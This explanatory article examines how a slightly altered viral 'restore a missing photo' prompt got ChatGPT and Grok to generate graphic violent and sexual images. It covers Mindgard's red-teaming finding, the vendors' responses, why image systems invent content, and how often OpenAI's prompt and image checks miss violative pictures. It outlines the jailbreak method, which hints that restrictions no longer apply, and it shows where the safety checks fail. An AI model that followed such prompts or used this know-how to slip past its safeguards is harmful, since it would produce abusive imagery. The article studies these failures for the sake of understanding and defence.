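# Viral image-generation prompts that become harmful after a one-word change: how they are found and why they are hard to block

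## What is a one-word jailbreak of an image generator, and what happened in 2026?

An image generator is a program that draws a picture from a written description. Many people use one through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. These companies prohibit some kinds of pictures, especially sexual and extremely violent ones, and build safeguards to keep their systems from drawing them. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. "One-word jailbreak" is a loose name for a jailbreak that differs from a popular, harmless-looking request by only a word or so.

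One such case reached the public in June 2026. As a joke, people on social media had been asking a chatbot to restore a photo without attaching one, to see what image it would generate. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, changed the wording slightly and got ChatGPT to draw graphic violence and sexual abuse. The company later got violent and sexual pictures from Grok in the same way. OpenAI added safeguards, but Mindgard reported that further small changes got past them.

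### From a message to a picture

Such a chatbot usually uses two models. The chat model, a language model, reads the user's message and decides whether and how to call the image model, which produces the picture. The text the image model receives can therefore be quite different from what the user typed. When OpenAI was adding DALL·E 3, an earlier image model, to ChatGPT, The Decoder reported that the chat model checked requests for possible violations. It could rewrite a request to avoid a violation that looked unintentional, but it refused blatant violations, especially if the request contained terms on OpenAI's block lists.

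That arrangement works well for requests that name a subject, because the chat model can check the subject against the rules. When a request leaves the subject open, the chat model has much less to check, and some part of the system still has to choose what to draw.

The rules make up the provider's content policy, and a picture that breaks them is a violative image. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, OpenAI's policies prohibit sexual violence, intimate content without consent, child sexual abuse material and attempts to bypass the safety systems. OpenAI's guidance on how ChatGPT should behave also rules out erotica and extreme gore, except in contexts such as science, history, news and art. A picture of a wound therefore does not automatically break the rules, and a person or program has to judge the context.

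OpenAI has given itself less discretion over sexual images. In a letter about non-consensual intimate imagery, published on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said it maintains safeguards intended to stop erotic, sexual or otherwise adult images. The company had planned an "adult mode" that would permit erotic conversations in ChatGPT, but it postponed the launch in early spring 2026, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Looser rules are therefore unlikely to explain what Mindgard saw.

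Grok's terms of service warn users that suggestive or coarse language may lead to sexual or violent output, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. An image that plainly violates OpenAI's policy may therefore be less clearly a violation on Grok.

### Short jailbreaks and elaborate ones

Some jailbreaks take much more work than others. An elaborate one needs several turns of conversation, encoded or machine-optimised text, or a long constructed scenario. Mindgard had used an elaborate jailbreak on ChatGPT months earlier. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), Mindgard described in February 2026 how to move ChatGPT gradually from mild content to fake nude pictures of public figures.

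A single-instruction jailbreak is one short message in ordinary language. It takes no technical knowledge and hardly any effort, and anyone who sees it can copy it. Mindgard found one by starting with a viral prompt, an instruction to an image generator that many people copy and share. It changed a word or two to create an altered prompt, which made the generator produce prohibited pictures. Unlike many jailbreaks, the altered prompt did not ask for a crime scene or otherwise name the prohibited content.

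Researchers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system break its rules so that its developer can fix it. Mindgard, founded by Lancaster University computing professor Peter Garraghan, does this commercially. Jim Nightingale, a safety and security researcher at the company, found the altered prompt.

### The joke, and when it began

The joke depended on a small failure in some chatbots. When asked to restore a photo that nobody had attached, they drew one instead of pointing out that the photo was missing.

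Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (8 June 2026) identifies a post on X by a user named Kris Kashtanova as the apparent source of the discovery. Replies to the post were full of strange and often frightening pictures from ChatGPT. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews covered the craze the same day in *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* and described the results as grotesque and surreal.

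The Android Authority reporter tried the joke on ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT kept replying, correctly, that there was no photo, and produced unsettling pictures only after the reporter changed approach. Gemini produced pictures right away. Most were odd but fairly harmless, though the third seemed to the reporter to border on illegal, and the outlet decided not to publish it.

The third picture deserved more attention than it got, because it came from Gemini, which Mindgard's findings do not name, and from somebody who was trying out a joke. The Indian Express, citing Mindgard, adds that the viral prompt already produced many highly sexualised pictures on ChatGPT before anyone altered it. The people sharing the joke meant it to be harmless, but the pictures they received were not always so. Changing a word or two made an existing bad tendency much worse.

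Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, dates the company's audit to early May and calls the prompt viral at that time, but press accounts of the craze date from about a month later. The simplest explanation is that the prompt was circulating among users in May and journalists noticed it in June. Neither of the 8 June articles rules this out. TechNews wrote only that users had "recently" pointed out the behaviour, and Android Authority hedged its attribution to Kashtanova.

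Mindgard may also have misremembered the order slightly. But the BBC reported that Mindgard notified OpenAI in May, and OpenAI did not dispute that date in the statement it gave in reply. This is weaker support than it seems, because the BBC probably got the date from Mindgard. Mindgard's July timeline gives exact days but covers only Grok. Early May remains the best available date for the ChatGPT audit, though it depends on Mindgard's account.

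### The ChatGPT case

Mindgard wrote that its researchers could make the joke's creepy pictures far more objectionable by changing "just a word or two". Some showed people with severe injuries or under restraint, in places with signs of sexual violence. Others showed nudity and sexual posing. The people were artificial, and all were adults. Nightingale said the pictures left him shaken and in tears.

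Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, according to a BBC report relayed in Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). It is unclear what OpenAI did next. Nairametrics says OpenAI attempted a fix that the researchers easily got around, while IBTimes UK says only that the researchers believe OpenAI tried to block the prompt. The more cautious wording is justified because an outsider who finds that a prompt has stopped working cannot tell whether the company blocked it, changed something else in the system, or did nothing and the model happened to refuse a few times.

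The BBC then contacted OpenAI, and by 18 June it had published its report and other outlets were retelling it. The BBC named the model as GPT-5.4. Accounts differ on whether this was the latest public version of ChatGPT at the time. InternetUA calls it the second most recent, but no account calls it obsolete. A more important gap is that the coverage identifies the chat model, GPT-5.4, but not the image model. Readers can't tell from the coverage which of the two determined the subject of the pictures.

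OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against this type of prompt. It also said that it combines automated systems with human review and blocks prohibited material that users try to upload. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts that refer to an attached image when there is none, and said it was working on getting ChatGPT to ask for the missing file. That change would remove the behaviour the joke depends on, however the user worded the prompt, whereas a safeguard against a type of prompt has to recognise that type.

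Recognising the type was hard, if Mindgard is right. Its researchers told the BBC that further small changes still produced prohibited pictures after OpenAI had added its safeguards. In July Mindgard was still waiting for a fix it considered satisfactory. It wrote that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour after only a minor variation of the prompt. It guessed that OpenAI had put a fairly simple classifier (a program that sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden) in front of the model and left the underlying tendency alone. Mindgard can observe that a variant works, but it can only guess at the reason because it cannot see what OpenAI installed.

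After the February work, OpenAI had also said that it had fixed the weakness behind the fake nudes, but Mindgard told the BBC that another method still worked and supplied a new example. By Mindgard's account, OpenAI had twice within a few months announced a fix that failed, once against an elaborate attack and once against a single short instruction.

Accounts also disagree about when Mindgard published its report on the altered prompt. Malwarebytes, writing on 1 July, says the report came out on 22 June and OpenAI responded to the BBC afterwards. That order cannot be right, because accounts from 18 June already quote both Nightingale's report and OpenAI's statement. Perhaps Mindgard reissued or revised the post on 22 June. Malwarebytes also says OpenAI had apparently not responded to the May report by then, which fits the other accounts if an automated acknowledgement does not count as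 a response.

### The Grok case

Mindgard found the same problem in xAI's Grok on 11 June 2026, a week before the ChatGPT story broke. According to its timeline, it wrote to xAI's safety address on 12 June and received an automated response the same day. Mindgard published the finding on 14 July, 32 days after its report, and the timeline lists no further reply. Axios, which had the finding as an exclusive, asked the company (which it calls by its newer name, SpaceXAI) for comment and received none.

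According to Axios, Grok produced pictures of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. The prompt never explicitly asked for such content, so the warning in Grok's terms of service about users who type suggestive or coarse language does not really cover the case. Still, Mindgard's complaint about Grok is milder than its complaint about ChatGPT. It judged Grok's pictures closer to horror films and glossy erotic magazines, and ChatGPT's closer to amateur photographs of real abuse. It called the Grok pictures socially unacceptable and in need of closer regulation, rather than a breach of the company's stated rules.

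Garraghan told Axios that the same technique could be adapted to make deepfakes (fake pictures of identifiable people), though Axios does not report seeing an example from Grok. If he is right, the harm would extend well beyond pictures of people who do not exist. Grok was already under scrutiny over deepfakes, and a lawsuit over sexual deepfakes of children was in progress.

### How literal is "one word"?

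Mindgard described the change as "a word or two", and the press mostly wrote of a "slightly altered" or "modified" prompt. "One word" is therefore the low end of the company's claim, and is best read as a rough description of the size of the change rather than an exact count.

To measure the effect of a one-word change, a tester would take the viral prompt, change exactly one word, run both versions many times on the same model on the same day, and count the policy-violating images from each. Mindgard's July post contains no such comparison. It also refers to the prompt "and its subsequent variations", so the pictures the public heard about in June and July may come from several wordings, some further from the joke than others.

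The number of changed words also depends on the starting prompt. The viral prompt was unusual, and people had shared it precisely because it got chatbots to do something they should not do. Whoever altered it started with a prompt that already had this effect. The altered prompt differs from an ordinary request for a picture by much more than one word.

Garraghan called the altered wording a "perfectly innocent-looking instruction", and it named no violent or sexual subject. But Mindgard's and Malwarebytes' descriptions of the method suggest that the wording was not wholly neutral about what sort of picture would be acceptable. A short, common word can carry most of a sentence's meaning, so the case is less mysterious than the headlines made it seem. It is still serious, because a safeguard that looks for forbidden subjects would find none in the text.

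### What was shown and what was claimed

The central claim about ChatGPT is fairly well supported. The BBC saw how the researchers used the prompt and reviewed some of the resulting pictures. ChatGPT had given one of them a title that correctly described it as a grim crime scene, so the researchers probably did not misread an ambiguous picture. OpenAI, which had the most reason to object, did not deny that the pictures came from its system, and said it had investigated and added safeguards. That response does not confirm everything Mindgard alleges, but adding safeguards suggests the problem was real.

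Mindgard's July post gives no success rate for the altered prompt on either chatbot, and neither do the accounts in Nairametrics, IBTimes UK and Axios. The handful of pictures that the BBC saw could be typical of what the prompt produces, or they could be the worst few from a very large number of tries. It is normal and honest for researchers to pick the clearest examples to show that a problem is real, but without a success rate, readers can't tell how likely an ordinary user would be to get such a picture.

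The evidence on Grok is weaker because the one outside attempt to reproduce the result failed. Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it, but Grok repeatedly refused to generate an image. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited content, and it shared a video of the jailbreak working the weekend before the article was published. The video supports Mindgard's claim but isn't independent evidence.

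Both could easily be telling the truth, because image generators respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5 per cent. A journalist who tried ten times would see only refusals about 60 per cent of the time, while someone who kept going would have a better-than-even chance of success after 14 attempts. If *p* is half a per cent, the journalist would see ten refusals 95 per cent of the time, and the persistent user would need about 139 attempts for an even chance. Mindgard's reply is compatible with both figures, but the products would be very different. A bored teenager would find the pictures in a few minutes if the rate were 5 per cent, whereas at half a per cent hardly anyone would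 find them by accident, though a determined person still could.

The company may also have changed Grok between the video and the test, or the accounts may have had different settings. The claim that it "eventually works" is hard to refute unless someone specifies a maximum number of attempts.

Several of Mindgard's wider claims are less well supported than its central one. In its July post, the company says that the prompt and its variations work on "a variety of other models", but it names only Grok besides ChatGPT. Its contrast between ChatGPT's realistic pictures and Grok's glossy ones is an impression from a sample of unstated size. Garraghan suspected that more testing would produce material bad enough to involve the police. Mindgard chose not to look, which was probably right, so nobody knows whether his suspicion was correct. The company also attributes the pictures to the models'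 training data, but the pictures alone cannot establish that.

Mindgard also sells independent red-teaming. In its July post, it lists organisations' need for this service among the main lessons, and it ends by offering a free checklist to companies that use AI. It therefore has a reason to choose the most shocking pictures and the most quotable phrases, such as "skeleton key". It has much less reason to invent a result, because it showed the method to the BBC and gave the prompt to Axios, either of which could have exposed a fabrication. Its commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how general and frequent the problem is, but only a slight reason to doubt that it exists.

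In the coverage, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, who was not involved in Mindgard's research, called the task of preventing misuse "mountainous" and said that better protections tend to lead to new ways around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported a year earlier that jailbreaks could override the safeguards of every system it tried. These statements make a jailbreak of ChatGPT's image safeguards unsurprising, but neither Chowdhury nor the Institute vouched for the altered prompt.

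Testers can count and report their attempts, as other tests of Grok show. In one cited by Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and to 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, even though the reporters running the test had said that the people concerned did not consent. Those tests measured something else, so their rates do not apply to the altered prompt.

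## Why can a request for a missing photo produce a harmful picture?

A request to restore a photo relies on the photo for its subject. If the photo is missing and the chat model carries on anyway, the system has to invent a subject. Chat models overlook missing pictures surprisingly often. They invent a harmful subject much less often, and the changed word seems to have made that more likely.

### Overlooking the missing photo

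*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chat models describe images they were not given. The researchers collected questions about images in 20 subject areas, removed the images, and put the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding the kind of instructions common in such tests raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

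OpenAI got a much lower rate for GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode still answered confidently 9 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for the earlier model o3. OpenAI's test used different questions and settings from the other test, so the rate probably depends heavily on both. Neither source gives a figure for GPT-5.4, the model in the ChatGPT case. More capable models do not reliably do better. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones, and *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports a similar impression from just two questions.

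The habit probably comes from training. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out that training examples pair each question with the picture it is about, so a model is never trained to say that the picture is missing. When the researchers added examples with blank or mismatched pictures, where the correct response was to decline, their models stopped describing blank images. This is good evidence that training causes the habit, although these models generate text rather than pictures.

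Chatbots also recognise empty requests inconsistently. ChatGPT had noticed the missing attachment when Android Authority tried the joke, but it drew something strange when the reporter uploaded a blank white image. Gemini had invented pictures when nothing was attached, but it correctly returned the blank image unchanged. The outlet suspected that the cause was the wording of the viral prompt, which demanded a picture and limited how the chatbot could reply. One reporter's trial can't establish this, though it fits the finding that extra instructions make models more likely to describe absent images. ChatGPT told the reporter that it had hallucinated the scene, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's account of its own workings is also generated text.

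### Filling in the scene

A chat model can ask for the missing file, but an image model can't. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) note that image models always produce something, even when the prompt contains terms they do not know. Among more than 750,000 pictures from the generator Midjourney, the researchers found closely similar images recurring under unrelated prompts. So when a prompt has little usable content, the model may fall back on something it learned rather than produce a neutral or random picture.

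Even ordinary prompts leave many details unspecified. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat although the user mentioned neither sex nor clothing. The prompts in the dataset behind *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) deliberately omit details such as age, background and the number of people so that researchers can study how image models fill them in. A request to restore a missing photo omits even the subject, which these prompts still name.

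OpenAI once designed ChatGPT to fill such gaps with text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the chat model GPT-4 expanded a vague request into a more detailed prompt and passed that to the image model. Asked only for a portrait of a veterinarian, GPT-4 wrote several fuller scenes. It sometimes added too much, including people the user had not mentioned. Given the viral prompt, a chat model working this way would describe a plausible photo and send the description to the image model. An engineer could then read the description and see that the chat model had chosen the subject.

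The newer arrangement may leave no such trace. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of GPT-4o itself, which can also transform images it is given. If one model both reads the request and generates the picture, it would not have to write down its choice of subject. Either arrangement could have produced Mindgard's pictures, and OpenAI has since changed the product again. In September Simon Willison (2026), who writes a blog on AI tools, noted the release of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

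### How a word can change the picture without describing it

A simple formula covers both arrangements:

p(picture | prompt) = Σ_s p(s | prompt) × p(picture | s)

Here *s* is a scene, meaning a rough idea of what the photo shows, such as a wedding or a traffic accident. The term p(*s* | prompt) is the weight the system gives to that scene given the prompt, and p(picture | *s*) is the chance of a particular picture given that scene. The sum runs over all possible scenes. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the prompt affects the picture only through the scene, although a prompt can also set the style. The formula does not imply that the system contains an actual list of scenes.

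If a prompt asks for a red bicycle, the model will almost always draw one, and adding a word usually changes little. But a request to restore a missing photo could produce anything that people photograph. Any added word that appears more often with some kinds of photo than others will then make those kinds more likely, even if it doesn't name what is in them.

The following invented numbers show how large the shift can be. Suppose that 1 per cent of the photos the system might produce are graphic, so the odds of a graphic one are 1:99. Suppose also that a certain word is 50 times as likely to accompany a graphic photo as a non-graphic one. By Bayes' rule, adding the word multiplies the odds by 50, to 50:99. The graphic share rises from 1 per cent to 50/149, or about 34 per cent, although the prompt still contains no violent or sexual subject.

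The share of harmful pictures after the word change depends as much on the starting share as on the word. The same word would raise a starting share of 0.1 per cent to just under 5 per cent, and one of 5 per cent to about 72 per cent. The viral prompt may have started with a fairly high share, since The Indian Express mentions sexualised pictures from the unaltered joke.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest why imagined pictures might be unusual. Their equation for answering a question about a missing image has the same form as the formula above, in which the model averages over the images that its training data make likely. People mostly take and keep pictures of noteworthy things, so the average leans towards the noteworthy. The researchers use this to explain a result from *Mirage*. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, "normal" was among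 the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often.

Imagined old photos might tend to be grim in the same way, but the analogy is loose because people usually ask for a diagnosis when they fear something is wrong. It is therefore partly reasonable for a model to infer disease from the question.

Ahmed and colleagues also simplify their average by assuming that the model always produces the single most likely image. If image generators worked this way, a word would have no effect until it made a graphic scene the most likely image, and then every picture would be graphic. The joke produced many different pictures, which fits the average better than the simplified version.

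OpenAI has published an example of a word affecting something it does not describe. It gave DALL·E 3 two prompts for a concert with a woman playing the violin and a man playing the guitar, which differed only in whether the man was Asian or African. "Asian" also changed how the violinist looked, but "African" did not, and nobody could have known that from reading the prompts.

### Training data or a hint in the prompt?

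Mindgard's researchers emphasize what the models learned. Nightingale, quoted by Malwarebytes, said that the dead woman in one of his pictures was "based on someone", or was a compilation of images of murdered women. Mindgard wrote in July that a company that trains a model on offensive images can't expect guardrails to stop them resurfacing. Some researchers assume something similar. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) calls training data the primary reason image models can generate harmful content.

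In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by training the same image model several times on collections with different shares of unsafe images. They used a classifier to check 10,000 pictures from each version. Nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial, so the rates of unsafe pictures are far higher than ordinary users would see.

| Training images | Outputs judged unsafe |
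|---|---|
| No images that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| 1.2% flagged images (the original mix) | 20.6% |
| 5% flagged images | 25.5% |
| 9.6% flagged images | 26.4% |
| No images that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none that the main classifier flagged | 23.1% |
| No flagged images, then further training on safe images | 25.3% |

More unsafe images in training clearly led to more unsafe output. But even with the strictest filtering, 13.6 per cent of the output was unsafe, and the researchers conclude that the model can probably combine individually safe pictures into unsafe ones. Further training on safe pictures made the output less safe, perhaps because it made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic.

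Nightingale's inference about the dead woman therefore doesn't follow. He could be right, since image models sometimes memorise individual training pictures. But a model could also assemble a picture of a dead woman from film stills and photographs of people asleep.

In the same experiment, every version of the model produced about 1 per cent unsafe pictures on the 1,000 harmless prompts, however many unsafe images it had trained on. Friedrich and colleagues regard even that 1 per cent as classifier noise. This suggests that the altered prompt was not neutral, but the experiment was not designed to test prompts that leave the whole subject open, which might behave differently. OpenAI had also found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic, most noticeably in images of women. Those pictures were mild compared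 with what Mindgard describes.

Training data alone can't explain why the altered prompt produced much worse results than the viral one. Changing a word in a prompt doesn't change what the model trained on, so if both prompts ran on the same system, their different results must come from the wording, apart from chance. Training data can explain why the system was able to draw harmful pictures, and perhaps why the viral prompt produced a few.

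Malwarebytes and Mindgard describe the wording differently. According to Malwarebytes, the technique led ChatGPT to respond as if the original photo had been extremely graphic. On that account, the hint made graphic scenes more likely and the system drew one, roughly as a human restorer would rely on a remark about what a ruined print used to show.

Mindgard stresses that it requested no subject and only indicated that the restrictions no longer applied. This may have made the chat model less likely to refuse, letting through graphic pictures that it would otherwise have stopped. But saying that restrictions are lifted also hints at what the picture should show, because people rarely say this when they want a harmless picture. In the text that a language model learns from, mentions of waived rules probably appear near the things those rules forbid.

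Both descriptions can be true, because a prompt can name no particular subject and still suggest what sort of picture to expect. They may also refer to different wordings, since Mindgard used several variations. Mindgard is the more reliable source on its own prompt, and Malwarebytes discusses it in only one sentence, but even Mindgard's version contains enough of a hint to matter.

Graphic Online reported Garraghan's claim that the AI produced gory and sexualised images of "its own volition". That claim is weak. The particular subject may well have come from the system, but if the prompt's wording leaned towards forbidden material, the prompt contributed to the result.

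Pretending that a missing photo exists might affect the result even without a hint about its content. Asadi and colleagues compared questions to GPT-5.1 that treated a missing image as present with questions that told the model there was no image and asked it to guess. The model did worse when asked to guess, and the researchers suspect that the two framings engage different ways of answering. On present evidence, a hint in the wording is the most likely reason the altered prompt was so much worse than the joke. Nobody has published a test that would show how much a weaker tendency to refuse contributed.

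### Why ChatGPT's pictures looked different from Grok's

Axios and Mindgard both described Grok's pictures as more stylised than ChatGPT's. Garraghan told Axios that the difference could come from the models' training data.

That is possible, but the companies' systems differ in many other ways. A developer may train its model further on attractive pictures, which makes all its pictures look more polished. A chat model may add words about lighting or style when it rewrites a request. If an image check blocks realistic gore more reliably than stylised gore, researchers would see a larger share of stylised pictures. The request could also be responsible, because someone who wants an old photo restored presumably wants the result to look like an old photo. ChatGPT may have followed that implied instruction more closely than Grok.

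Friedrich and colleagues' results also show that it is hard to infer training data from the pictures a model produces. Replacing the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model, cut unsafe output from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent with the same training images. The mix of unsafe output also differed from the mix of unsafe images in training. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that those images added to unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9 per cent and accounted for 1.8 points.

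The contrast shows that both systems could produce prohibited material, and that the same weakness can cause different kinds of harm in different products. A realistic picture of abuse is more likely than a glossy one to be mistaken for evidence of a real crime. To confirm that the two systems differ in style, Mindgard would need people to rate a large set of pictures without knowing which system made each one.

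### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A tester with permission could compare the viral prompt with four slight variations: one that hints at the content without mentioning restrictions, one that mentions restrictions without hinting at the content, one that does both, and one that does neither. The tester would run all five versions side by side and count refusals separately from images that violate policy. If the hint alone raised the share of violating images about as much as the hint and restrictions together, the main explanation would be that the model infers the content from the prompt. If the variation with neither raised the share just as much, the system would be unstable in a way that neither Malwarebytes nor Mindgard describes.

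A mention of restrictions is harder to interpret, because it might make the model less likely to refuse, or it might act as a hint that the picture should be graphic. Testing an image model without safeguards would settle this. That model would have no refusals to loosen, so if mentioning restrictions still made its pictures more graphic, the words must be acting as a hint.

To test whether training data matters, the tester could run the same five versions on the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained, which are available to researchers. If the altered wording increased harmful pictures as much on the model trained with the smallest share of unsafe images as on the one with the largest, those images would hardly matter to this effect. If the increase was larger on models with a greater share of unsafe images, wording and data would be combining to cause the harm. These models have no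 chat model in front of them, so this would test only the image model's part in the failure.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A few dozen runs of each version would easily distinguish 1 per cent from 34 per cent, but distinguishing 1 per cent from 3 per cent would take nearly 800 of each by the usual statistical standards.

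## What checks stand between a prompt and a picture, and how much do they catch?

OpenAI runs several checks that could have stopped the pictures Mindgard describes. The company lists these checks in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and safety of new models, and for its recent image models it also reports how often the checks failed in its own tests. In one test from April 2026, they caught 96 per cent of the images that broke its rules. That is a good result for a single attempt, but users can try as often as they like, and the checks may do much worse on a particular prompt.

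### One request, step by step

If a user asks ChatGPT to restore a photo but attaches nothing, the chat model reads the message first and can refuse or ask for the file. OpenAI called the chat model the first line of defence when it built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, because a request the chat model declines never reaches the image model.

If the chat model goes ahead, the request is checked before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that assess the request and refuse it if they flag it as breaking the rules. A separate AI model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model and trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all the text and pictures going into the image model and can stop the process there.

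Uploaded pictures get extra checks, especially to protect children. In the 2025 system, software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected and reported confirmed matches and banned the accounts involved. A classifier also estimated whether an upload showed a realistic child, because OpenAI did not let users edit such pictures at the time. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97 per cent of those showing realistic children, but a fifth of the images it flagged did not show one. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Developers can often catch more of the images they are looking for this way, by accepting more false alarms.

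When the photo is missing, upload checks can't help, and the other safeguards can check only the prompt's wording until the picture is generated. Mindgard's altered prompt didn't mention a forbidden subject.

After the image model generates the picture, the safety reasoning model examines it before the user sees it. For the altered prompt, this is the most important check, because violence that is absent from the text should be visible in the picture. But the policy it applies has exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, and aimed to prevent realistic graphic violence only "in certain contexts". An invented old photo of an injured person provides little context for applying that policy.

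OpenAI also monitors use after pictures are generated. It can then act against an account, but too late to stop the first picture.

In tests in 2025, OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get prohibited pictures. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks cut the share of unsafe results for violent, abusive or hateful imagery from 8.6 to 4.8 per cent. It also raised the share of acceptable requests that the system wrongly refused from 8.3 to 20.5 per cent.

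On a separate set of prompts based on real-world use, the chat model's refusals lowered the share of unsafe results only from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent. A likely reason is that the chat model rarely refuses requests that look ordinary. If so, its refusals would also do little to stop the altered prompt, although Mindgard tested a chat model more than a year newer, which may behave differently.

### What the checks caught in Images 2.0

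OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, about two weeks before the date Mindgard gives for its audit of ChatGPT, so Images 2.0 may well be the unnamed model that generated Mindgard's pictures.

To test the checks, OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce images that violate its policies, including violent and sexual ones. In instant mode, the standard way of generating a picture, the prompts yielded 3,112 images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 images, or 22.0 per cent, violated the policies.

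OpenAI then worked out whether each check would have caught each of the 685. It scored both checks on every violative image, including those that the prompt check would have prevented by stopping the request. This makes it possible to see how far the two checks overlap:

| Violative images, instant mode | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
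| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check caught 87.3 per cent of the 685 unacceptable images, and the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent. At least one check caught 658 of them, or 96.1 per cent, which left 27 that would have reached the user. The other 2,427 images were acceptable, so OpenAI counts 99.1 per cent of the attempts as having a safe outcome.

The 99.1 per cent figure is high largely because the image model produced an acceptable picture 78 per cent of the time even without the checks. The 96.1 per cent figure is a better measure of the checks themselves. Neither figure seems to include refusals by the chat model, since every prompt yielded an image, so ChatGPT as a whole may have done somewhat better.

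### Two checks are better than one, but not by as much as it seems

If one check misses 12.7 per cent of violative images and another misses 22.8 per cent, it is tempting to multiply the two. That gives

0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029,

so about 2.9 per cent of violative images, or 20 out of 685, should get past both. The actual figure was 27, or 3.9 per cent.

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. In this test the failures were slightly related. The image check missed 11.3 per cent of the images that the prompt check had caught (60 of 529), but 17.3 per cent of those that the prompt check had missed (27 of 156). These numbers are small, and a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in 20 even if the checks were independent. Still, there are reasons to expect some relation.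 Both checks apply the same policy, so a borderline case is hard for both, and a developer that trains both is likely to leave some of the same gaps in each.

The 17.3 per cent figure is more relevant to the altered prompt than the 3.9 per cent figure. A request that names nothing forbidden will probably pass the prompt check, leaving only the image check to stop the picture, and about one in six test images in that position got through. This is an average over many different prompts, but it shows how much the combined recall depends on both checks having something to recognise.

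### Why thinking mode makes fewer bad pictures and the checks miss more of them

ChatGPT can also generate pictures in thinking mode, where it reasons about the request and can search the web first. In this mode the same prompts produced so few violative images that OpenAI had to run the prompts repeatedly to measure the checks reliably. The 6,944 attempts produced 464 violative images, or 6.7 per cent. The image check caught 76.9 per cent of these images and the prompt check caught 47.8 per cent. Together they caught 87.5 per cent and missed 58 images.

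So thinking mode made far fewer violative images, but the checks missed 12.5 per cent of them, against 3.9 per cent in instant mode. Putting both modes on the same scale shows what happened:

| Per 1,000 attempts | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violative images produced | 220.1 | 66.8 |
| Caught by at least one check | 211.4 | 58.5 |
| Missed by both checks | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Thinking mode cut the number of policy-violating images by 70 per cent, but almost all of the reduction was in the kind of images the checks already catch, so the number that got past the checks hardly changed.

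OpenAI explains the first half of this by saying that it trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by drawing a milder version of what the user asked for. It does not explain why the checks then catch a smaller share, but the likely reason is that thinking mode removes the easy cases. The thinking model can soften plainly forbidden requests that the checks would also have caught, so the violative images that remain come mostly from requests whose problem is harder to detect.

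The prompt check's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the image check's by only 10, which fits this explanation. The thinking model and the prompt check both work from the text of the request, so they will tend to remove the same cases.

Another possible cause is that thinking mode may produce more complicated pictures, in which a violation is easier to overlook. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by comparing how well the checks work in each mode, using only prompts that produced violative images in both. If the checks still did worse in thinking mode, the removal of easy cases could not be the whole explanation.

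Either way, the lower recall does not mean that the checks had become worse, and the drop in violative images did not make users much safer on this test. The result that matters to users is the leak rate, the share of attempts that end with a violative image on the screen:

leak rate = share of attempts that produce a violative image × share of those images that the checks miss

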